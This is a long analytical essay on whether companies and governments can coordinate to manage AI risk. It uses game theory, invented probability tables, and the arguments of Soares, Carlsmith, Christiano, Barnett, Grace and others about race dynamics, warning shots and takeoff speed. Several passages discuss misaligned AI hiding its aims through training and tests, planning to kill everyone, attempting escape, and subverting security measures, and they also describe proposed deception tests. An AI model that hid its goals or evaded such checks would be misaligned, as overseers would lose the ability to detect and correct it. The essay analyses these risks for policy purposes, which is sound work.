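A does better by continuing whether B pauses (70 against 54) or continues (30 against 14). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 30, although both would prefer the 54 they would each get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply to the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's essay on such traps, summarises Alexander's point that both prisoners can see the better outcome from the beginning and still fail to reach it.

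Yudkowsky isn't surprised that people fail at prisoner's dilemmas when nobody can enforce a deal. He is frustrated when a group is stuck in one equilibrium although a better one exists, as with the journals. The race can be either kind of problem, depending on how dangerous the laboratories believe it is. Suppose they come to think the chance of catastrophe is 50% if one of them continues and 60% if both do. A laboratory now does better by pausing if its rival pauses (an expected 54 against 50), but still does better by continuing if its rival continues (24 against 10). Both pausing and both continuing are now stable, as in Carlsmith's example of two rival countries.

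With these payoffs, a joint pause needs enforcement, such as government fines for breaking it, until the risk from one laboratory continuing alone passes 46%. Beyond that point, each laboratory mainly needs confidence that the other will stop. The threshold would be lower for executives who consider extinction far worse than losing a race. Technical optimism inside the laboratories can therefore make coordination harder, and a government that wants a pause may get further by convincing the laboratories of the danger than by appealing to their consciences.

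### Too hard for the time available

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the inadequacy argument a central place in his estimate of AI risk. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reduces Carlsmith's argument from six premises to three. Soares puts 85% on the relevant AI systems being possible and affordable by 2070, 95% on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and 95% on the deployed misaligned systems disempowering humanity. Multiplying the three gives 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

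Soares thinks even 77% is somewhat low. When he quickly filled in the six-premise version, he got 69%, and he blames the multi-stage fallacy for the lower figure. Someone who cautiously gives every step 50% gets 12.5% after three steps and about 1.6% after six, whatever the subject.

The 95% for the second premise reflects a judgement about people as well as technical pessimism. The premise covers only systems that look attractive enough to deploy, and Soares thinks that systems won't have to look very attractive to be deployed. He expects the final stage of AI development to resemble *Catch-22*, in which everybody in the war is fumbling, more than *Saving Private Ryan*, in which soldiers honourably carry out a mission.

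He gives some examples of this endgame. Developers discover that an AI is planning to kill everyone, and they retrain it until the plans no longer appear, which hides the problem without removing it. Worried employees have too little influence to stop a release. A government obtains a copy of a dangerous system and uses it recklessly, so the developers decide that releasing theirs is the lesser evil. In each case somebody has noticed that alignment has failed, and the system goes into use anyway. Soares's figures therefore don't separately measure his views on alignment and on institutions, and other people's answers to the same premise may also mix the two.

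Soares also says he expects alignment to be too hard to finish in the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He does not expect it to be harder than anything humanity has ever attempted. Difficulty here is relative to a deadline. Suppose a forecaster has the following credences (again invented) about how long alignment would take once the first sufficiently capable system exists.

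| Time needed to solve alignment | Credence |
|---|---|
| Under six months | 10% |
| Six months to two years | 20% |
| Two to ten years | 40% |
| More than ten years | 30% |

A forecaster might put the chance of failure at 90% if rivals leave only six months for safety work, 70% if a company with a long lead uses it to gain two years for that work, and 30% if governments agree on a pause and enforce it for ten years. Her view of the technical problem is the same in all three cases, but someone who hears only the 90% figure might think she considers alignment close to impossible.

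Soares, explaining his disagreement with Carlsmith, wonders whether Carlsmith expects researchers to solve alignment before the window opens, expects a longer window, expects researchers to understand what they are handling, or thinks alignment is easy enough to solve quickly. Only the last is purely technical. Soares rejects the longer window because it would need "civilization-wide coordination", which he thinks our civilization cannot organise. Most of his hope for survival depends on having more time than he expects, and he would give much better odds if AI of this sort arrived after 2070.

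But the length of the window doesn't depend only on institutions. Soares also thinks that an AI's power can rise suddenly as its thinking improves, much as a design for a tiny machine that is 90% right doesn't produce 90% of a working machine. If so, there would be little time between a manageable system and an unstoppable one, even with excellent regulators. So a pessimist about technology and a pessimist about institutions could both predict a short window, for different reasons.

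Commenters disagreed about which part of the case matters most. One wrote that Soares had given no decisive argument that powerful systems will develop dangerous goals despite their training, and that this uncertainty should rule out confident predictions of disaster. Another replied that optimism about global coordination was a much bigger factor in people's estimates, and that the optimists were badly wrong about it. Both can be right, because coordination could make up for a hard technical problem by delaying development long enough, but the delay would hardly matter if the problem turned out to be easy.

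Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) lists what a laboratory would need to handle the endgame well: trustworthy leaders, the ability to keep dangerous research private, strong security, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, and staff who think about alignment in the right way. A laboratory needs all six, since excellent alignment research won't help if a thief steals the model or a chief executive overrules the researchers. If a laboratory had a 70% chance of meeting each condition, and these chances were independent, it would meet all six only about 12% of the time. But a well-run organisation is likely to be good at several of them, so multiplying the chances exaggerates the difficulty. Soares sees the same mistake in Carlsmith's method, but here it favours the pessimists.

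Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) depends less on bad management. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They compare AI developers to alchemists, who experimented without a theory that could predict the results. On this view, a more careful laboratory would hardly improve our chances, and they call for an international agreement to halt such development. This assumes that governments can reach and enforce one. Their pessimism is mainly about what institutions are doing now. They accept that institutions could do much better, and point out that humanity has so far avoided nuclear war.

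### Dickens's comparison with Apollo

*Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (Dickens, 2026) bases the argument on the laboratories' behaviour rather than on a theory of equilibria. Dickens contrasts the effort on alignment with the Apollo programme, whose engineers ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. He writes that if we solve alignment, it will be because we got lucky, and he does not see how anyone could put the risk of extinction below 25% on the current course.

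He cites many complaints as evidence. AI capabilities receive more than 100 times as much investment as safety. The companies that have an alignment plan all intend to use AI to solve alignment, which he takes as an admission that humans can't do it in time. Cryptographers usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it, and he sees no comparable caution in AI. He also thinks that AI companies pass over pessimists for powerful jobs, so the people most likely to insist on safeguards have the least power to do so. If he is right, the information problem is worse than in the case of the babies, because the laboratories are selecting leaders who will discount the warnings.

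One of Dickens's complaints closely matches the race example. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell short, and he condemns the February 2026 version for dropping this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Laboratory A reasons the same way when it expects B to continue. This reasoning may be bad for everyone, but nobody at Anthropic has to be careless or dishonest to follow it.

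Dickens's list supports the word "lucky" better than it supports the 25%. Somebody could accept every complaint and still think there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy enough for a careless civilization to manage. If they put the risk of failure at 90% otherwise, and ignore the small risk in the easy case, their estimate is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%. To push the estimate above 25%, Dickens also needs a claim about the technical problem. He argues that experts disagree widely about how hard it is and that companies act as though they were almost certain it is easy. That is a reason for the companies to be less confident, but a forecaster could still look at the arguments and find easy alignment likely.

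In the comments on the essay, Dickens admitted that he had made many strong claims and spent little time justifying them. He had short or medium timelines in mind, and agreed there would be a good argument for a figure below 25% if superintelligence were 30 years away. If superintelligence arrives through anything like current techniques, he guesses the chance of extinction is 80%. Another commenter pointed out that an AI takeover need not kill everyone, and cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2023 estimated a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most humans.

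Even Apollo was not always cautious. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it. The programme succeeded partly because it survived its mistakes and learned from them. Dickens doubts that AI developers can count on solving alignment by trial and error, and if he is right, they would have to do better than Apollo did.

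### How far the examples reach

Stories of institutional failure are easy to collect, and writers choose which ones to tell. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book, Yudkowsky calls his own favourite example "cherry-picked". He had claimed that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money, and a careful friend asked how a non-economist could know this. Soon afterwards a new governor greatly expanded the money supply, and the economy, which had been shrinking, grew by 2.3%.

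Yudkowsky concedes that this was an unfair test of the opposing view, which recommends more deference to experts. Governments try only the most mainstream of his proposals, and Nobel laureates had already criticised the bank. One good year of growth also doesn't prove the policy caused it. He warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism can invent an inadequacy argument for almost anything. A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, describes people who see a broken system, assume they can win by doing better at the one thing they care about, and fail.

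His categories are also loose. He fits cognitive biases into his scheme by counting them as a kind of information problem, which he himself calls a sleight of hand. A scheme that can fit nearly any failure helps explain past failures, but it is less useful for predicting where the next ones will occur.

Several of his examples also ended in partial success. He used to cite infections from the tubes that hospitals put into patients' large veins, which hospitals could have halved with a five-item checklist. He dropped the example after finding that these infections had fallen by 43% nationwide, with hospitals still only partly following such precautions. Japan changed its policy. By 2016 American doctors could apply for a special permit to give babies fish oil once their livers were damaged. These institutions responded, but very slowly, and people died in the meantime. That delay is bad news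 about AI if there are only months to act, and much less so if there are decades. These cases support Soares's version of the argument, which requires only that institutions be slow, better than the general claim that civilization cannot solve its problems.

Whether failure in one field predicts failure in another depends on what the fields have in common. Yudkowsky's own theory implies that adequacy varies a great deal, since he regards the short-term pricing of large companies' shares as the best thing our civilization does. Adequacy varies in medicine too. Anaesthetists' patients died at a fairly steady rate for more than two decades, until the profession adopted new safety standards in the 1980s, and the rate eventually fell to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. Yudkowsky quotes the legal scholars Hyman and Silver, whose explanation is that patients often sued anaesthetists,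 each operation usually had only one anaesthetist, and anaesthetists who broke the standards were much more likely to lose in court.

AI laboratories have some of these features. There are few leading companies, so an agreement between them would involve far fewer parties than a reform of academic publishing, and victims of ordinary accidents can sue. But nobody can sue after an extinction, and developers can't learn from a long record of extinctions as anaesthetists learned from past accidents. So the success of anaesthesia is a better guide to how institutions will handle everyday AI accidents than to how they will handle loss of control.

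Even after COVID-19, governments have not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares considers its benefits dubious and its defenders a handful of academics, so he doubts that governments would restrain an industry with huge profits and popular products. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, although he is more hopeful about institutions in general. The comparison is reasonable for political opposition but less informative about public fear, because most voters have never heard of gain-of-function research, while many use AI every week.

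The argument would be worthless if its supporters could read every event as confirmation, for example by treating both a government's inaction and any law it passes as signs of inadequacy. Soares partly avoids this by making a prediction that could fail. He invited readers to bet on whether the world would conclusively stop gain-of-function research after the pandemic, and he bet that it would not.

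Winning such a bet gives him only a little support, because optimists would have expected much the same. Suppose a pessimist gives a worldwide ban a 2% chance and an optimist gives it 10%. If no ban comes, the evidence favours the pessimist by only 98 to 90, or about 1.09 to 1. If a ban does come, it favours the optimist by 5 to 1. Outcomes that surprise the pessimists are therefore much more informative than the failures they expected, and some people do respond to them. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project cited the policy response when they lowered their estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

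## The argument that institutions will adapt

Some people who take AI risk seriously still expect institutions to cope with it, though few of them think highly of governments. They expect help from fear, commercial self-interest, businesses' slowness to adopt anything new, and sometimes over-caution. Pessimists have a counterargument to each.

### Alarm, delay and over-caution

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares imagines developers who catch an AI planning to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans disappear. Carlsmith, whose replies appear alongside the text, expects a much bigger reaction if the head of a leading laboratory saw a plan with a step in which everybody dies. He is less sure what would follow milder signs of bad intent, and thinks this also depends on the state of the race. That uncertainty is a large concession, because an AI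 clever enough to be dangerous would have good reason to hide the worst evidence.

Carlsmith also expects more time than Soares does. In his main scenario, researchers spend years working with AIs capable enough to show the real problem, and they improve their methods, partly with the AIs' help. He expects long delays between building a system and using it widely. An army wouldn't hand its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it acquired, and electricity and self-driving cars both spread slowly. He attributes these delays to bureaucracy, regulation and ordinary fear of new things, and doesn't assume anyone is being especially responsible.

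He also thinks developers deploy AI gradually, so he finds it misleading to picture a "big red deploy button" that they press once and hope for the best. They release a system to a few users, watch what goes wrong, and give it less freedom if they don't like what they see. Any of these steps could be fatal, but the chance of that depends on how much they have learned by then.

Soares replied that once AIs contribute a lot to AI research, the endgame has already begun. The speed of progress might determine whether it lasts three months or three years, but he thinks survival depends far more on how well prepared people are when it starts.

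Carlsmith argues that incompetence can help. People are suspicious of technology that seems new, frightening or ethically strange, and they react strongly to small accidents. Nobody died in the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, yet American utilities, which had already been cancelling reactors, ordered no new ones for about three decades. Someone who thinks this was a foolish response to a fairly safe source of energy could still expect equally foolish caution about AI to save lives. But caution has to address the right danger. A public that is angry about deepfakes and lost jobs might get strict rules on both, and leave a laboratory free to train a system that nobody can control.

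Carlsmith and Soares also discussed a disaster in which an AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone stops it. Carlsmith could imagine it leading to research bans, intense international cooperation, and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to change people's minds, but he doesn't expect it to happen, because an AI able to kill 50 million people would probably be able to kill everyone, or would be soon. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and was considering changing his own numbers. In this example they mostly agree about how governments would respond and disagree about AI.

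### Regulation before any disaster

Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, objects to what he calls "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". One of his examples is a 2022 story by Marius Hobbhahn about the coming decades. In it, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, another AI tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre, and the public forgets such things as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Stefan Schubert answered that people understand oil spills and don't expect each one to be worse than the last. He argued that harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them much more.

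Barnett thinks the events of 2023 supported Schubert. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held hearings, and leading AI scientists signed a statement that mentioned extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. He gives three reasons to expect such responses to continue: people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI will improve noticeably over years rather than overnight, and people naturally worry about being killed by a machine.

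Oliver Habryka, another writer on AI risk, had told Barnett that he still didn't expect governments to require tests that a deceptive AI couldn't fool. Barnett responded that there was a 60–90% chance that American regulations adopted before 2035 would include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, question it after altering its internal settings to make it, in effect, drunk, or have a second AI check its answers for lies. He doesn't claim that any of these methods is foolproof. If deception turns out to be very hard to catch, he expects researchers to show this and regulators to tighten the rules.

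One commenter on Barnett's essay blamed the earlier pessimism on the libertarian politics of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people who worry about AI live and where people distrust government partly on principle. Barnett said he broadly shares this outlook but still expects governments to regulate a frightening new technology by default, though he doubts they will do it well. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to stop piracy, and the law also made it illegal to bypass copy protection even when nobody infringed a copyright. Some critics think this discouraged cryptography research and left computers less secure.

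The 2023 evidence was weaker than it looked, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and a summit or a statement commits nobody to much. It did show that officials can pay attention before anyone dies, contrary to the story of the forgotten disasters. But attention helps only if somebody knows what to require, and Barnett admits that alignment might be so hard that no normal amount of regulation would be enough. He sees no strong evidence that it is. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a page of his brief posts, he says he expects the technical problem to be manageable because judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it. People should therefore be able to train an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, and then use that AI to help train the next. So he is confident in regulators partly because he expects their task to be feasible.

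### Safety that companies pay for anyway

A company loses customers if its AI deletes their files or lies to them, so it has a commercial reason to pay for research into making AIs do as they are told. Markets and regulators can punish a dangerous product even if no one involved cares about humanity's long-term future. In October 2023, for example, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about six metres along a street in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the business the following year.

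Christiano (2022) rejects this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, although he wrote the essay to explain why he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. People usually solve technical problems by building something, watching it fail and fixing it, but Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. An AI that behaves well because it shares its developer's aims and one that is waiting for a better opportunity to pursue different aims are equally good at writing software. Customers will pay the same for both, so a developer earns nothing extra by being able to tell them apart.

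A reader who mostly agreed with Christiano disputed this part, arguing that many commercial uses might depend on alignment because nobody could run a power grid with an AI that kept doing unsafe things. That is a good reply for faults that appear in normal use, but Christiano is worried about faults that don't appear until later.

He is pessimistic about institutions in general. He thinks that even if everyone agreed AI was dangerous, there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. He calls a ban on powerful AI a hard policy problem, one that needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed when less was at stake.

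Christiano's comparative optimism comes mostly from his view of alignment research, not of institutions. Yudkowsky argues that developers must align the first dangerously powerful AI at the first attempt. Christiano agrees, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker AIs and deliberately built examples of misalignment. He says the lack of pressure from ordinary failures makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one much less.

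Christiano also thinks institutions need to do less than Yudkowsky supposes. Yudkowsky's hopes rest on a "pivotal act", in which one laboratory uses an aligned AI to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one. Christiano thinks aligned AIs could lower the risk gradually by helping with alignment research, giving convincing demonstrations of the danger, and taking up the opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit. He thinks it would be historically unusual for an ordinary political effort to restrict dangerous AI to succeed, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks survival is. He expects governments to respond strongly to any company that tries to seize power with its AI. He also says that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, and that people may well fail even if it is easy.

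### Technologies that people slowed down

Even if commercial pressure won't make AI safe, people may still be able to slow its development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) notices a double standard among people who worry about extinction. They were willing to try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, but dismissed persuading enough people not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She thinks they mistake strong economic pressure for irresistible pressure.

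Her examples are technologies that would probably have been valuable but were held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering have all developed more slowly than they could have. Hardly anyone clones humans or edits their genes, although no treaty forbids it in every country, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Useful technologies can also be delayed for a long time without any opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

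Grace adds that coordination needn't involve treaties. Almost everybody avoids eating sand because they know it would do them no good. If superintelligence is likely to kill whoever builds it, building it is just as pointless, and wide agreement on that would achieve much of what a ban would. But she concedes that some developers may be committed to the opposite view, and others may risk the future for a chance of success now.

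Some of the technologies on the list had few eager buyers, and others bring benefits too slowly to start a race. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than 20 years for the clones to grow up, whereas a better AI is useful on the day it is finished. Non-proliferation has kept the number of nuclear states small, but more than one country has acquired nuclear weapons despite it.

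Genetic engineering, also on Grace's list, is a clearer case of success. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because a new bacterium might escape and spread disease. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but to hold off on the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules binding on the scientists it funded.

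Several conditions made this easier. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same source of money. The pause lasted only months, and hardly anyone was making a profit yet. Biologists also had a fairly cheap precaution, which was to use weakened bacteria that died outside the laboratory. AI has few leading developers too, but they have enormous revenues, and researchers haven't agreed on any precaution as dependable as those bacteria. Openness also mattered, and it wasn't universal. While Western biologists were publishing their safety rules, the Soviet Union was using the same techniques in a secret weapons programme.

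AI developers do share a few key suppliers. As Carlsmith points out in his 2026 essay on restraint, the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, such as TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, which builds machines that TSMC needs. Governments can count and inspect data centres, but they would find it much harder to check whether a rival country is secretly working on better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer paused and that trend continued, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

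Restarting is awkward too. Within one country, a regulator can certify a company's AI without building any itself, as aviation regulators certify aircraft. International inspectors would need to see the secrets of the American and Chinese projects, and each government would assume that some inspectors were passing its secrets to the other. Carlsmith guesses that a large group of countries could hold back dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but he sees serious and possibly fatal obstacles to a pause of several decades. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the chance of keeping everyone paused indefinitely between 1% and 10%, if AGI isn't very difficult to build. The two estimates are compatible, and how reassuring a pause of a few years should be depends on how long alignment takes.

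### Getting by with modest competence

In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky (2023) sets a lower standard for institutions than in his earlier work. He had already written two stories in which humanity avoids catastrophe because a leading laboratory and an organisation that sets and monitors standards make many good choices. The new essay's title responds to Yudkowsky's suggestion in 2022 that, with survival so unlikely, people should at least try to die with dignity. Karnofsky argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on misalignment barely grow in size or influence after 2023.

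One reader of *Success without dignity* wasn't reassured, because social media companies had made few efforts to prevent the harm their products might do to society, the food industry had done little about obesity, and the reader saw no sign that people were getting better at cleaning up after new technology. Both industries could keep making money while the harm grew, so they fit Christiano's worry well. They are a weaker guide to how a company would respond to a fault that threatened its own directors' lives.

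Whether modest competence is enough depends on how hard the problem is. Suppose two forecasters agree about what institutions of each quality would achieve. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding takeover with modest competence | 99% | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of avoiding takeover with high competence | 99% | 95% | 40% |
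| First forecaster's credence in this difficulty | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Second forecaster's credence in this difficulty | 5% | 15% | 80% |

With modest competence, the first forecaster expects humanity to avoid takeover about 70% of the time, and the second about 23%. The first will say that people usually muddle through, and the second that our institutions are nowhere near good enough. If a survey asked them only whether institutions were adequate to the problem, they would seem to disagree about institutions, although they agree on every number in the top two rows. With high competence, the first forecaster's estimate rises by 16 percentage points and the second's by 28.

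### Slow spread and scattered defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, question whether the problem will arrive quickly enough to overwhelm anyone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan says he expects AI to transform the economy over decades. On catastrophic risks, he says "we have work to do but we're on track".

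Part of their case is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. After an AI gains a new ability, somebody has to build a product around it, firms have to reorganise their work, and everyone involved has to comply with regulations. Each step takes time, during which regulators can watch the technology in use. Regulation also slows diffusion, so demanding regulators give themselves some of that time.

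Garfinkel, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, had made a similar point about gradual progress in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). He argued that if AIs improve step by step, institutions have time to prepare, and safety problems should show up in small failures before large ones. He admitted that governments have known about climate change for a long time and still aren't dealing with it properly, but he thought we were much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

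The other part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is resilience. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares it with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in a few trusted hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so it fails once a dangerous model leaks. Resilience spreads the defences across society. For example, software companies fix weaknesses that an AI could exploit, and laboratories check who is ordering synthetic DNA. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that nobody can foresee most of AI's effects, so policymakers need to be able to react quickly and shouldn't expect to prevent every harm.

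Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident in governments than this argument suggests. They warn that unless policymakers "get their act together" and invest heavily in resilience, governments will have to resort to harsher, less effective measures. They also treat the diffusion argument and the resilience argument as separate, and acknowledge that many readers accept their view of the economy but not their view of safety. Those readers have a point, because a hospital may take ten years to adopt a new AI, but the company that built it can use it for AI research the same week. Christiano thinks the time between AIs that only do research and development and AIs that control everything could be less than a year.

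*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from a gradual start. The effects of AI may arrive slowly at first, but that doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies, or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. The paper adds that their policy advice may still be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more necessary.

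### What AI would have to be like

Each of these arguments could be right about institutions and still fail because of some fact about AI.

| Reason for optimism | What it needs to be true of AI |
|---|---|
| Alarming evidence makes developers and governments act | Misaligned AIs give themselves away while people can still stop them |
| Slow adoption buys time | The danger comes from wide use, and not from AIs at work inside the companies that built them |
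| Companies pay for safety to protect their profits | The faults that could lead to takeover also make an AI worse at its job |
| Countries agree to slow down | Progress needs scarce equipment that inspectors can find, and alignment takes years and not decades |
| Modest competence is enough | Alignment is easy or moderately hard |
| Many separate defences hold | No AI, or group of AIs, can get past most of them at once |

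Some discoveries about AI would weaken several of these arguments at once. Suppose researchers found that AIs routinely learn to hide their aims throughout training and testing. Developers would see fewer alarming plans, customers would keep buying the product, and inspectors would pass systems they should stop. Forecasters would then have good reason to expect institutions to respond worse, even though they had learned nothing new about companies or governments.

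Institutions would adapt more easily to other kinds of alignment difficulty. If the main obstacle were that AIs kept misunderstanding instructions in obvious ways, alignment might take just as long to solve, but customers would complain, regulators would have accidents to investigate, and companies would lose money until they fixed the problem.

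## Warning shots and the speed of AI progress

The hope that institutions will adapt depends a good deal on warning shots. If AIs reveal their faults while people can still correct them, companies and governments can react to what they see, without needing unusual foresight. Some pessimists doubt that a warning will come, while others doubt that anyone will heed it. People who argue about whether warning shots "work" often don't distinguish these two doubts.

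### Four things that have to go right

An alarming event has to happen before AI is capable of causing a catastrophe. People with power then have to recognise that misalignment caused it, and not an ordinary bug or a careless user. Their response has to be large enough for the danger, and it has to take effect before more dangerous systems exist. The table gives an optimist's and a pessimist's probability for each step, supposing that the earlier steps have gone well. (The numbers are invented.)

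| Step | Optimist | Pessimist | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event happens before the danger point | 0.9 | 0.5 | How AI's abilities grow, and whether misaligned AIs act early or wait |
| People recognise it as misalignment | 0.8 | 0.5 | How clear the evidence is, and who gets to see it |
| The response is proportionate | 0.7 | 0.3 | Politics, commercial pressure, and whether anyone knows a remedy |
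| The response comes in time | 0.8 | 0.3 | The speed of AI progress and the speed of lawmaking |
| All four | 0.40 | 0.02 | |

The last row is the product of the others: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the optimist and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.02 for the pessimist. The optimist's figure is less than three times the pessimist's at every step, but the totals differ by a factor of about 18. Even the optimist thinks a typical warning shot is more likely to fail than succeed.

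The first step is mostly technical, the third is mostly institutional, and the other two are mixed. Suppose someone shares the optimist's view of the first and last steps, which depend heavily on how AI develops, and the pessimist's view of the middle two. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11. With the views swapped, the result is 0.08. Either kind of pessimism alone removes most of the hope, so someone who has given up on warning shots for technical reasons will sound much like someone who has given up on politicians.

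Soares's complaint about Carlsmith's six premises applies here too, since splitting any hoped-for outcome into steps tends to lower the probability people give it. Soares thinks people should split survival into steps as well as catastrophe. His example is someone who believes humanity needs 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity would still have some chance if one of the three were missing.

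There may also be several warnings. With three independent chances, the optimist's 0.40 becomes about 0.78 and the pessimist's 0.02 becomes about 0.07. But the same governments and companies would judge all three events, so the chances aren't independent, and a poor reaction to the first would suggest poor reactions to the others.

### A narrow band of capability

Soares thinks a serious warning probably won't happen. To give one, an AI must be able to do enormous damage but unable to take over. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he expects this range of capability to be narrow and hard to hit. A million hours of work by six-year-olds might get nowhere on an engineering problem that a million hours of work by 14-year-olds would solve. He thinks that if developers spend years bringing AI from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey, it might then pass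 the important threshold in a weekend.

Carlsmith was not convinced that abilities arrive so abruptly. The aeroplanes of 1903 flew only a few hundred feet, and it took time to build one that could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. But he found it plausible that one large increase in a model's size could greatly improve the quality of its thinking.

How long AI stays in the band between dangerous and unstoppable depends on how fast it improves. Suppose that an AI has to become twice as capable, on some measure, to cross the band, and that serious failures come at random about once every six months. The chance of at least one failure in *t* months is then 1 − e^(−t/6). If capability doubles every year, AI spends twelve months in the band and the chance is about 86%. If capability doubles every month, the chance is about 15%, even though the AIs are just as badly aligned.

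A near miss can be a warning shot without doing any damage, as when testers catch an AI trying to escape. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI safety often assumed that the situation would go quickly from seeming fine to being lost, with no public display of misalignment in between. That assumption looks weaker now that AI systems have turned out to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

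But near misses are easy to dismiss. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* passed on a remark that the essayist Gwern made while writing about a Microsoft chatbot that had threatened its users in 2023. Gwern said that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. By definition nothing terrible happened, so people can disagree about whether an incident was a warning shot or a minor bug that a patch will fix. One contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought the best evidence would be an AI that subverts security measures with impressive technical skill and in a way only misalignment could explain, though milder versions would look harmless.

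So an event that makes one of the first two steps likely tends to make the other unlikely. Small failures are likely to happen early but are hard to interpret, while a disaster that convinced everyone would require an AI close to the danger point. Anyone who gives both steps a high probability needs to have the same sort of event in mind for each.

### Why beliefs about speed affect both pessimisms

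Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff leaves researchers few failures to learn from and legislators little time to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

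Suppose two forecasters agree on the following figures (again invented).

| | If takeoff is fast | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that alignment is hard | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability that institutions respond adequately | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Suppose two people agree that alignment has an 80% chance of being hard if takeoff is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. They also agree that the chance of an adequate institutional response is 10% if takeoff is fast and 60% if it is slow. One of them is 90% sure of a fast takeoff, so her probability of hard alignment is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, and her probability of an adequate response is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The other is only 10% sure of a fast takeoff, so his probabilities are 0.35 and 0.55. She is much more pessimistic than he is on both questions only because she thinks a fast takeoff is more likely.

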